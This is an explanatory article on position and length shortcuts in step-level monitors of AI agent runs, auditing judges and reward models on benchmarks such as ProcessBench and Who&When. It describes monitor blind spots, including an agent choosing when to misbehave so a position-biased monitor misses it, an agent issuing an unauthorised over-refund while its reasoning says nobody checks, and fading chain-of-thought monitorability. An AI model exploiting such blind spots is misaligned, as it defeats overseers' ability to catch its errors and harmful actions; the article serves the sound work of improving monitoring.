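# Position and length shortcuts in step-level monitors of long agent trajectories

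## What step-level monitors do, and what would count as a shortcut

A step-level monitor is a system, usually a language model, that reads the record of an AI agent's work and flags steps or whole runs that went wrong. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to search files, run commands, query databases and send messages, often with no person watching. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things effective monitoring can detect. Large developers already run such systems on their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that combines probes on a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) with a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders.

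A monitor can do well in tests for the wrong reason. If the bad steps in the test data mostly come near the end of a run, a monitor whose scores rise with the step number will catch many of them, whatever the steps contain. If failed runs are mostly long, a monitor that flags long records will do well too. Either monitor may miss a harmful action near the start of a short run.

A trajectory, or run, is the ordered sequence of steps an agent takes on one task, and the transcript is its written record. A step is one unit of the run: a piece of reasoning, a message, or a tool call with its result. Researchers define steps differently. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 human-labeled agent runs, counts each agent message as a step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) combines a thought, a tool call and the tool's result into one step. "Step 12" can therefore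 fall at quite different points in a run, depending on the dataset.

### One run, four kinds of monitor

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund a kettle, and the agent takes five steps:

1. It looks up the customer's account and finds a match.
2. It looks up the order: one kettle, $40, opened.
3. It reads the returns policy, which sets a 10% restocking fee on opened goods.
4. It issues a refund of $40, and the payment tool accepts it.
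5. It writes to the customer that the refund is on its way.

Step 4 is wrong because the policy allows a refund of only $36. Nothing in the environment stopped the agent, and the closing message reads as it would after a correct refund. The example follows Mohammadi's simulated support desk, where the payment tool also executes refunds that the written procedure forbids. The outputs in the table are invented but typical.

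| Monitor | What it reads | What it returns for the kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | The request and the steps so far | A correctness score per step: 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.10, 0.60 |
| Prompted LLM judge | The request, the transcript and written instructions | "Faulty. Step 4 ignores the restocking fee." |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | The agent's written reasoning, with or without its actions | Suspicion 85 out of 100, citing the reasoning before step 4 |
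| Sequence classifier | The transcript as one sequence | Probability that the run failed: 0.81 |

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each reasoning step for correctness. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known one, trained on mathematics with 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The paper scores a whole solution by multiplying the step scores, which gives about 0.05 for the kettle run. This product depends on length. If every step scores 0.98, five steps give 0.90 and fifty give 0.36, so a cut-off of 0.5 passes the short run and flags the long one. If the scores are accurate, independent probabilities, the long run is more likely to contain an error. But if 0.98 is just the highest score the model ever gives, the long run was flagged only because of its length.

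The name "PRM" is also used for models with two different targets. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for models that assess whether the current step is correct, and uses "value model" for one that estimates the chance of still reaching the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that other papers define PRMs as something close to value models. The difference matters for questions about position because the chance of eventual success can properly change as a run nears its end, while a $40 refund under this policy is wrong wherever it occurs in the run.

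A prompted LLM judge is an off-the-shelf language model that is given the transcript and a set of instructions, with no training for the task. Fan and colleagues had 20 models label every agent step as +1 (correct), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). The distinction between prompted judges and PRMs is not sharp. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes generative PRMs that write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step in turn, in one version after a written rationale, and then give a yes or no on the whole solution.

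Chain-of-thought monitors read the agent's reasoning, which may reveal things its actions don't. Before step 4, the agent might have written that working out the fee is a bother and that nobody checks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and answer, or all messages, and found the reasoning substantially more informative than actions and outputs in almost every setting. This evidence is weaker in newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

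A sequence classifier is a model trained to label a whole trajectory or each step in it. One common kind is the outcome reward model. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers train it by copying the final outcome's label onto every token (word or word fragment) of the solution, so the model learns to predict the final outcome at each point. In the kettle run, even the account lookup in step 1 would be labeled "failed", although it didn't contribute to the failure.

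### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor's hit rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good items it flags. Neither rate means much without the other. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs and told two judges to check every step. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones. A judge with 14 billion parameters flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones.

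Mohammadi then showed the larger model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the model could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so its apparent hits reflected only its general tendency to flag runs.

The word "positive" is used differently in the literatures on monitors and PRMs. For a PRM, a positive is a correct step, so a "false positive" is a wrong step scored as correct, which for a monitor is a miss. Mohammadi uses "false positive" for a flag on a clean run, which is a false alarm. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepts 95.4% of correct steps and rejects 30.7% of wrong ones. In monitor terms, its hit rate is 30.7% and its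 false-alarm rate is 4.6%. The paper's "false-positive rate" of 69.3% is the share of wrong steps that the model accepts. GenPRM-7B, also in the comparison, has a higher hit rate of 73.9%, but its false-alarm rate is 47.8%.

When a monitor returns a score, both rates depend on where its operator sets the cut-off. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. However, shortcuts can also raise AUROC. If bad steps cluster late, a monitor that returns only the step number will have an AUROC well above 0.5.

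### A shortcut is something an experiment can show

A monitor has a position shortcut if its verdict on a step changes with the step's position in the transcript, even though the step's content and correctness stay the same. It has a length shortcut if its verdict changes with the length of the step or the transcript while content and correctness stay the same. Testing for either shortcut means changing only the position or length and checking whether the verdict changes.

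In the kettle run, an experimenter could insert thirty harmless lookups between steps 3 and 4. The refund would move to step 34 but be just as wrong, so any change in its score would come from its new position or the longer trajectory. Inserting the lookups after step 5 instead would lengthen the trajectory but leave the refund at step 4, which helps separate the effect of position from that of length.

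Correctness is harder to hold constant when a step is moved. If the experimenter moves the refund to before the agent has read the policy, the refund becomes wrong for a new reason. Agrawal and colleagues use this in training by taking a later step from a solution, offering it as the next step at an earlier point, and labeling it wrong there. The final root of a quadratic equation may be valid mathematics, but it does not follow from the opening line. A PRM that rejects the root at that point is correctly responding to the order of the argument.

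The worry has a precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done without the premise, yet the classifier correctly labeled 67% of SNLI, a standard dataset on which always choosing the most common label gives 34%. It used clues, which they called annotation artifacts, that came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Negation was a clue that the hypothesis was false. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were true given the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language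 Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such artifacts in hypotheses written by language models as well.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) draw the parallel with agent monitors in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They add that the clue in language inference was in the text, whereas the clue when naming the failing step is mainly in the position of the label.

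If a label can be guessed from part of the input, the test allows a shortcut, but we can only suspect that any particular monitor takes it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore retested three strong models on the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% to 72.7%, a large drop but still far above chance. It seems to have relied on the artifacts but also to have been able to do much of the task without them. The same may well be true of monitors, so how much a monitor relies on a shortcut matters as much as whether it relies on one at all.

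### Four causes of the same pattern

If a monitor's results differ between early and late steps, or between short and long runs, the cause could be a shortcut, but also a true difference in base rates, a labelling convention or a loss of sensitivity in long texts.

A true base rate reflects the runs themselves, in which bad steps are more common in some places than in others. Fan and colleagues found that errors in question-answering tasks often start with the initial reasoning or the format, while tool-heavy tasks tend to fail later, through policy violations. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of their four task sets and shorter in the fourth. Fan and colleagues attribute this exception to the fourth set's strict rules for ending a run. The relationship between length and failure can even reverse within one corpus. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service data, transcript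 length alone separates failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks and 0.456 on retail tasks, where the failed runs are slightly shorter.

A labelling convention is a rule for where annotators place a label. When an agent gives up, no single step ruined the run, so Naagarajan and Streif's convention is to label the point where it gives up. Even the kettle run would get different labels under different rules. Lightman and colleagues supervise only up to the first mistake, so step 5, a polite message about a wrong refund, would have no label. Fan and colleagues extend an error label to all later steps that depend on the error, so step 5 would get −1.

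Loss of sensitivity means that a monitor becomes worse at telling bad steps from good ones as the text grows. Hit rates alone cannot distinguish this from a shortcut, but hit and false-alarm rates together often can. For example, a monitor might flag 40% of bad steps and 5% of good ones early in a run, then 70% and 20% late in it. Its threshold has effectively dropped, but its ability to tell bad steps from good ones has barely changed. Another monitor might flag 70% of bad steps and 20% of good ones in short transcripts, but 40% and 20% in long ones. Its hit rate falls while its false-alarm rate stays the same, so it is less sensitive in long transcripts. Real monitors can show both changes at once.

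### How a correct base rate becomes a wrong verdict

A base rate and a shortcut do not exclude each other, since a monitor can learn the one from the other. Suppose that in the training data 2% of early steps are bad and 20% of late steps. The monitor meets a step whose content is four times likelier if the step is bad than if it is good. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the step is bad are the odds before reading it, multiplied by four:

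- Early: 2/98 × 4 = 8/98, which is a probability of about 7.5%.
- Late: 20/80 × 4 = 80/80, which is a probability of 50%.

With a single threshold of, say, 30%, the monitor flags this step late in a run but passes the identical step early. To reach 30% early in the run, the content would have to be 21 times as likely in a bad step as in a good one, while late in the run 1.7 times is enough. This is a position shortcut by the definition above, because the verdict changes while the step's content and correctness stay the same. But on data like the training data, no other rule using the same evidence does better on average, provided 30% is the right threshold given the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

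The policy fails when the base rate changes. Suppose 20% of early steps are now bad, and 2% of late ones. An early step with this content is bad half the time, but the monitor still puts the probability at 7.5% and lets it through. Late in the run, it flags steps with the same content even though only about one in thirteen is bad. A new kind of task could cause this change, and so could an agent that chose when to misbehave.

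## How labels come to depend on position and length

A monitor learns base rates like these from its training labels, which depend on the annotators' rules as well as on the runs. The rules are mostly the same up to the first mistake in a run but differ in how they treat later steps.

### After the first mistake

For most of the labels in PRM800K, the mathematics dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected, people read a finished solution step by step, rated each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. This rule limited the work, since checking a solution then amounts to finding its first mistake. It also simplified the comparison with training on final answers, because both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.

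*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each of its 3,400 solutions with the index of the earliest wrong step, counted from 0, or −1 if every step is right. It doesn't label the steps after the first error, because "correct" becomes ambiguous there. For example, if one step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not reach the correct answer.

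Other datasets do label those later steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labeled that step and every step after it incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 annotated solutions. Each label records whether all the steps *so far* are correct, so a correct addition late in a solution is labeled incorrect if it follows a major mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses the same rule, and *GenPRM* (2025) automates it by setting the score of every step after the first error to zero. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also uses the rule, but acknowledges that a later step need not depend on every earlier one and that the labeling is a modeling choice.

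*BioPRM* (2026), which concerns laboratory protocols, uses the opposite rule. Under this rule, an early error does not automatically make unchanged later steps wrong, and one protocol can contain several separate errors. Fan and colleagues use an intermediate rule for agents, which carries an error forward only to the steps that depend on it.

The position of the label can also depend on how a mistake is defined. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. At three successive points in one training run, the *LeanPRM* verifier flagged a step earlier than the one ProcessBench labels in 158, 236 and then 379 cases. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference in definition explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but reports no direct test.

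### What training on a first-error index rewards

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives the usual training objective for such data. Let r_t be the model's probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the steps up to t. If the first mistake is at step j, the log-likelihood of that label is

log p(j) = log r_1 + … + log r_(j−1) + log(1 − r_j)

For a solution with no mistake, the last term disappears and the sum covers every step. Training maximizes the average of this quantity. With the scores given earlier for the kettle run, the probability of "first mistake at step 4" is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.90, or about 0.82. The score for step 5 is not used, so this example does not train the model on steps that follow a mistake.

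A model whose only input is the step number does best under this objective by setting 1 − r_t to the hazard, which is the share of solutions that go wrong at step t among those that reach it without an earlier mistake. The step number helps to predict the label only if the hazard changes from step to step, and in that case training rewards a model for using it.

### A run with a constant error rate

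Suppose every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, regardless of its position or what came before. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* that the index of the first mistake then follows a geometric distribution. The probability that the first mistake occurs at step k is 0.95^(k−1) × 0.05.

If the labels stop at the first mistake, each labeled step has a 5% chance of being wrong regardless of its position, so the step number alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

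If all later steps inherit the error, a step is labelled correct only if it and every step before it went well. The share of runs in which step k is labelled wrong is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% at step 1, 40% at step 10 and 92% at step 50. The step number alone then predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.68 on 10-step runs and 0.80 on 50-step runs, even though the agent is equally likely to make a new error at every step. This trend is a true base rate if the monitor's job is to judge whether the run is still on track, but an artifact of the labelling if its job is to identify which steps are wrong.

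Under any of these rules, the label of a whole run depends on its length. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a mistake, a 10-step run is free of mistakes with probability 0.95^10, or 60%, and a 50-step run with probability 8%. A monitor that gives long runs higher risk scores is therefore correct on such data. In ProcessBench, wrong solutions are longer on average than correct ones in all four problem sets, though the gap is sometimes small. The averages are 6.8 steps for wrong solutions and 6.0 for correct ones on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 8.9 and 8.7 on OlympiadBench.

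A length effect can also become a position effect. Outcome reward models train on the final outcome copied onto every part of the solution. In a dataset with equal numbers of 10-step and 50-step runs, where a run counts as failed if it contains any mistake, steps 1 to 10 are labeled "failed" 66% of the time and steps 11 to 50 are labeled "failed" 92% of the time, because only the long runs have those later steps.

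Even under the constant-error model, the first mistake in a failed run is more likely to come early, because a run can make its first mistake at a given step only if every earlier step was correct. Among failed 10-step runs, a monitor that always names the first step as the first mistake is right 12.5% of the time (0.05 divided by 0.40), compared with 10% for a random pick. Among failed 50-step runs, it is right 5.4% of the time, compared with 2%.

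First mistakes can therefore cluster in early steps even if those steps are no riskier than later ones. Zheng and colleagues report that a large proportion of ProcessBench errors fall in the first four steps on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In the constant-error model, where every step is equally risky, the first four steps of failed 10-step runs still contain 46% of the first mistakes. Showing that early steps are riskier would require dividing the number of first mistakes at each step by the number of solutions that reached it without a mistake.

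### Choosing failed solutions brings the cue back

In this model, labels that stop at the first mistake have a flat hazard only if the dataset includes runs without selecting among them. But in the phase that produced about 95% of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues ranked generated solutions with their best current PRM and gave labelers the highest-ranked ones that had reached a wrong answer. They expected labels on these solutions to be more informative because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. In the small first phase, which did not use this selection, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly.

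Agrawal and colleagues cite the imbalance as a reason to retrain PRMs on matched pairs of steps, but they explain it differently, saying that correct solutions are easier to collect and that a single wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. The arithmetic is sound, but the deliberate selection can explain why the dataset contains so few correct solutions, and an ample supply of them cannot.

Ye and colleagues used a subset of 150 problems from PRM800K's test split, with 1,152 steps, of which 129 (11.2%) are wrong. They describe the records as ending at the first error, so with one solution per problem, 129 of the 150 solutions (86%) would have failed.

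The imbalance alone would only make a model more likely to call any step correct. Selecting failed runs also makes the hazard rise with position. If we keep only the failed 10-step runs from the constant-error model, the first step is wrong 12.5% of the time, and a run that reaches step 10 without a mistake must make one there. If 14.2% of the runs are clean, as in PRM800K, the hazard still rises from 11% at step 1 to 32% at step 10.

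Differences in difficulty between problems have the opposite effect. If half the problems have a 2% error rate per step and the other half 20%, and runs aren't selected for failure, the hazard falls from 11% at step 1 to 4.5% at step 10, because the runs that are still error-free are mostly on the easy problems. The published totals for PRM800K aren't enough to determine which effect is stronger there.

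When records are cut at the first mistake, a monitor that reads the whole record can use a much cruder cue, which is whether a step comes last. In Ye and colleagues' subset, again assuming one solution per problem, a rule that flags every last step would catch all 129 wrong steps and wrongly flag only 21 of the 1,023 correct ones. Their judge cannot use this cue because it reads only the steps up to the one it is judging, but a sequence classifier could. When Zheng and colleagues compared benchmarks, they counted only 90 test solutions from PRM800K because the rest of its test set stops at the error.

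### Labels from sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labeler with a language model called a completer. To label a step, the completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times (eight in the paper's training data). The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach it, so three successes out of eight give 0.375. Both labels measure the prospect of eventual success, which is what a value model is trained to predict.

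That prospect changes with position even among correct steps. Suppose the completer also errs on 5% of steps and never recovers from a mistake. In a 10-step solution, a correct first step leaves nine more steps to get right, so its expected soft label is 0.95^9, or 0.63. A correct ninth step leaves only one, so its expected soft label is 0.95. Steps at or after a mistake get 0, and these are more common late in the run. The rise in labels for correct steps and the growing share of zeros cancel exactly, so the average soft label is 0.60 at every position.

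Zhang and colleagues drop all steps after the first 0 to avoid confusing the model. In this example, this undoes the cancellation, and the average soft label rises from 0.60 at step 1 to 0.95 at step 10. Dropping the later steps therefore adds a position cue to soft completion labels, although it removes one from correctness labels. Hard labels are more like correctness labels here, because at least one of eight completions almost always succeeds from a correct step.

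Completion labels are also noisy. Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step. Accuracy fell with more completions, probably because a lucky success becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues compared the labels on 860,000 solutions with an LLM judge's verdicts and kept only the solutions where the two agreed on the error's location, which was about 40% of the data.

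*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing whether the errors fall more often on early steps or late ones. It had four completers label ProcessBench solutions and compared the first error each one found with the human label. A completer places the error too early when it fails to reach the right answer from correct steps, which happens mostly on questions that are hard for it. It places the error too late when it repairs a mistake and still reaches the right answer. On questions the completer usually solves, most misplaced labels are too late, and small misplacements are more common than large ones.

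This locates the noise relative to the true mistake rather than by step number. Wang and colleagues don't break down the results of their check by position either. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) states that label noise depends on the step in practice, but its mathematical analysis assumes a constant rate. None of these studies measures whether completion labels are noisier at early or late steps.

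Labels are likely to be noisier at early steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that the share of successes among a few completions is only a rough estimate of the true chance of success. With eight completions, the standard error is 17 percentage points when the true chance is 63%, as at step 1 in the example, and 8 points when it is 95%, as at step 9. The difference between early and late steps is greater on hard problems. If the completer errs on 40% of steps, all eight completions from a correct first step fail 92% of the time, and the step is labeled 0. From a correct eighth step, this happens 3% of the time.

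Late labels have a different weakness. At the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the label depends only on whether the final answer is right. A flawed last step that states the right answer always gets a 1. Right answers with flawed reasoning are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

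Labels from a language model's own judgment can also depend on position. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a method that scores possible first-error positions for a batch of solutions together. The score could become spuriously high when every solution in the batch was assigned the same error position, wherever the real errors were, so the method needed a correction.

### Which rules supply a position cue

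The table assumes runs of equal length, a constant error rate and no selection by outcome, so any trend comes from the rule.

| Labelling rule | What the step number reveals about a step's label |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first mistake | Nothing |
| Judge every step separately | Nothing |
| Mark every step after the first mistake wrong | Late steps are much more often "wrong" |
| Copy the run's outcome onto every step | Nothing, but a cue appears when run lengths vary |
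| Hard completion labels, all steps kept | Late steps are more often "wrong" |
| Hard completion labels, cut after the first 0 | Almost nothing on easy problems; on hard ones, early steps are too often "wrong" |
| Soft completion labels, all steps kept | Nothing on average, though correct steps score higher late |
| Soft completion labels, cut after the first 0 | Late steps score higher |

Labels that mark the first error favour early positions when a monitor must find the mistake in a failed run, but they give it no positional cue when it judges each step in turn. Agent benchmarks can instead favour late positions, for instance when annotators blame the step at which the agent gives up.

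## Naming the failing step without reading it

When a benchmark's labels cluster at one end of the run, a rule that always picks that end can score well. The rule needs only the length of each run, so its score is easy to compute. Naagarajan and Streif computed it for 14 splits (separately scored parts) of five benchmarks that test whether a monitor can name the step that made a run fail.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task as automated failure attribution. It calls an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several qualify, the earliest counts. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours searching the logs for the decisive steps, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the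 labels before they discussed them.

Every run in such a test has failed, so a monitor only has to choose a step, and it scores a point if it names exactly the labeled one. It doesn't have to detect the failure, which a run's length can partly predict.

### Position rules and positional lift

Number the steps of a run from 1 to n. The audit scores three rules that read nothing:

- Always-first names step 1.
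- Always-middle names step (n + 1)/2, rounded.
- Always-last names step n.

It also includes a random guess, which is right with probability 1/n on a run of n steps. On the five-step kettle run, the three rules would pick the account lookup, the policy lookup and the closing message. None of them would pick the refund, which a random guess would pick one time in five.

The positional lift of a method f is its accuracy minus that of the best position rule:

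L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Choosing the best of three rules on the same runs used to evaluate it would inflate its score and understate the lift. Naagarajan and Streif therefore also choose the rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over 2,000 random divisions. On the splits in their main table, this lowers A_pos by 0.011 on average and by at most 0.046, and no lift changes sign.

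A small lift may be luck, so the audit adds a paired permutation test. If a method were no better than the rule, then on each run where only one of the two is right, which one is right would be a coin toss. The hand-crafted part of Who&When has only three such runs, and a simple text heuristic is right on all three, which gives it a lift of 3/58, or 0.05. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25 and the lift is no evidence of skill. Because the audit makes 30 such comparisons, it also applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results below 5%.

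### Always blaming the last step

Five of the splits come from tau-bench, a simulated service desk where an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders and succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Naagarajan and Streif compared the rules with two main methods on these runs. One, their internal localizer, picks the step where the agent's activations are furthest from their average in successful runs. The other, a GPT-4o judge, reads the numbered steps and picks one.

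| Split | Failed runs | Best position rule | Method | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench airline, Llama 8B agent | 34 | Last, 0.88 | Internal localizer, 0.53 | −0.35 |
| tau-bench retail, Llama 8B agent | 110 | Last, 0.96 | Internal localizer, 0.12 | −0.85 |
| tau-bench airline, Llama 70B agent | 39 | Last, 0.67 | Internal localizer, 0.31 | −0.36 |
| tau-bench airline, Qwen 7B agent | 47 | Last, 0.15 | GPT-4o judge, 0.32 | +0.17 |
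| tau-bench airline, Gemma 27B agent | 27 | Last, 0.41 | GPT-4o judge, 0.44 | +0.04 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | Last, 0.12 | Text heuristic, 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | First, 0.16 | GPT-4o judge, 0.30 | +0.14 |

The lifts come from unrounded accuracies. None of the positive ones survives the correction for multiple comparisons.

For the 8B agent, the internal localizer did even worse than its accuracy suggests. Fourteen of the 34 airline failures and 13 of the 110 retail failures have only one step, so any method that names a step gets those right. The localizer's retail accuracy of 0.12 means 13 correct answers out of 110, so it seems to have missed every retail failure with more than one step. By the same calculation, it got about 4 of the 20 longer airline failures right, while always-last got about 16.

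### Why the label is at the end

The tau-bench labels come from a program that replays the runs. Each task has a list of correct actions, which Naagarajan and Streif apply to a fresh database to obtain the target state. They then cut a failed run after each step in turn and check whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the target state. If this stops being possible at some step, replay has confirmed that step as decisive.

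In the kettle run, the answer changes at step 4, when the agent issues the refund. The first three steps only look things up, so the agent can still refund the correct $36 after each of them. The $40 refund then puts a payment in the records that the correct actions would not have produced.

The agent might instead read the policy and then hand the customer to a human colleague. The run fails because the customer gets no refund, but the correct refund remains possible after every step, so replaying the run reveals no step to label. By convention, the label then goes to the give-up point, which is the hand-off or, if there was none, the last step where the agent used a tool.

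Most of the labels are of this second kind. In a set of 596 failures by the 8B agent, generated separately from the runs in the table, replay confirmed a decisive step in 66, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. Among the 257 tau-bench failures in the table, it was 15.2%.

Naagarajan and Streif then scored the position rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step. The decisive step was now, on average, slightly before the middle of the run, and the best rule was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for a random guess. Choosing the last step no longer gave an advantage, but this is a weak test. Random guessing can only score this high if many of the runs are very short, and the best rule's 95% interval, from 28.9% to 60.5%, is wide enough to allow a sizeable effect of position.

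They conclude that position rules do best where few failures have a confirmed decisive step. This fits the retail runs, but something else seems to matter in the airline runs too. Replay confirms a decisive step in about 26% of the failures of both the Llama 70B agent and the Qwen agent, yet always-last is right on 67% of the Llama failures and 15% of the Qwen failures. This is probably because the give-up point is the last step only if the agent stops there. If the agent keeps writing to the customer after its last tool call, the labeled step comes before the last one.

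In the newer tau²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, replay confirmed a decisive step in 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures, so a low share of confirmed steps is not typical of agents in general. If a benchmark published this share, its users could see how many of its labels were set by convention rather than confirmed by replay.

### Judges that look for an early cause

The GPT-4o judge also scores below always-last on the three Llama splits, but it does so by naming early steps. Of the 70B agent's 39 failures, 32 have six or more steps. The judge named one of the first two steps in 18 of those 32 and the labeled step in 6. It named the labeled step in all 7 shorter runs.

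The judge's prompt asked for the decisive step but left out the convention that a run in which the agent gives up is labeled at the give-up point. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of this omission on a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B, by adding the convention to its prompt. Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on the 8B airline runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on the 70B ones, and it still judged correctly every run it had gotten right before.

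The original 0.41 is 14 correct answers, the same as the number of one-step runs in that split, so the judge had probably found none of the labels in the longer runs. With the convention in its prompt, it got 29 correct, one fewer than always-last. Much of the original error therefore came from a different reading of "decisive". The higher score doesn't show how the judge found the give-up points, because naming later steps would also have raised it. On the 8B runs, the judge's average answer moved from 14% of the way through the run to 54%.

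### Who&When and its published scores

The give-up convention can't explain results on Who&When, where people chose the labels after reading the logs. Its runs come from agent teams that a program assembled (the algorithm-generated part, about 9 steps per run) and from a single system that people designed (the hand-crafted part, about 52 steps per run). The decisive step lies on average 37% of the way through the algorithm-generated runs and 46% of the way through the hand-crafted ones.

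Several groups have since built specialized systems for the benchmark, including RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF. Naagarajan and Streif compared these systems' published accuracies with those of the position rules. They also added a rule that always picks the same step number, or the last step if the run is too short.

| System or rule | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 0.52 | 0.28 |
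| AgenTracer-8B | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| CORRECT | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| CHIEF | – | 0.29 |
| Best method in the original Who&When paper | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Best of always-first, -middle and -last | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best fixed step number, on held-out runs | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The published papers don't include their answers for each run, so the paired test isn't possible. The audit instead treats each published accuracy as a random draw and allows for uncertainty in the rule's score. By this test, RAFFLES beats all three basic rules on both parts, AgenTracer and CORRECT beat them only on the algorithm-generated part, and CHIEF beats them on the hand-crafted part. The original paper's best method does not beat all three on either part, and on the hand-crafted runs it is less accurate than always naming the last step.

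Naagarajan and Streif also ran the benchmark's own code, unmodified, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Given the whole log at once, the model found 19 of the 126 decisive steps in the algorithm-generated part, compared with 20 for always-first.

The fixed-step rule, which always names the second step, is right on 26% of held-out runs, compared with 14% for the best of the three basic rules. It overtakes the original paper's best method and cuts the GPT-4o judge's lead from 0.14 to 0.04. The three specialized systems are still well ahead, although the audit did not repeat its significance tests against this rule.

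Another rule names the step that was most often decisive in other runs of the same length. With unlimited data, no rule that uses only the length could beat it. On the algorithm-generated runs it scores just 0.20, probably because half of 126 runs, spread over many lengths, is too little to learn from.

A positive lift therefore shows only that a method uses information that the chosen rules don't. On Who&When, a method that always named the second step would have a positive lift over the three basic rules without reading any of the trajectory.

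Current general-purpose models reach the level of the best specialized systems. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the decisive step in 52% of the algorithm-generated runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 39% of the hand-crafted ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, about half the runs in each part of the data. Both scores are far above those of any position rule on the full data, but the paper doesn't report how a position rule scores on its test runs.

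### Where judges beat position

Six of the audit's 30 comparisons between a method and its position rule remain statistically significant after the correction. All six involve judges on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions labeled with their first mistake.

Naagarajan and Streif gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, 200 faulty solutions from each of the benchmark's four problem sets. On grade-school problems, Qwen found the first mistake in 52% of cases and Mistral in 49%, while the best basic rule scored 19%. On the harder sets, the models scored 28% to 38% and the rule 18% to 23%. Qwen's lead over the rule is significant on all four sets, and Mistral's is significant on two.

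Position helps little on ProcessBench, where the best basic rule is on average about 1.1 times as accurate as random guessing, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times on the agent benchmarks. The fixed-step and length-based rules raise the baseline by up to 8 points, but every judge still scores above it. The result also shows that the audit can use positional lift to identify a monitor that does read the steps.

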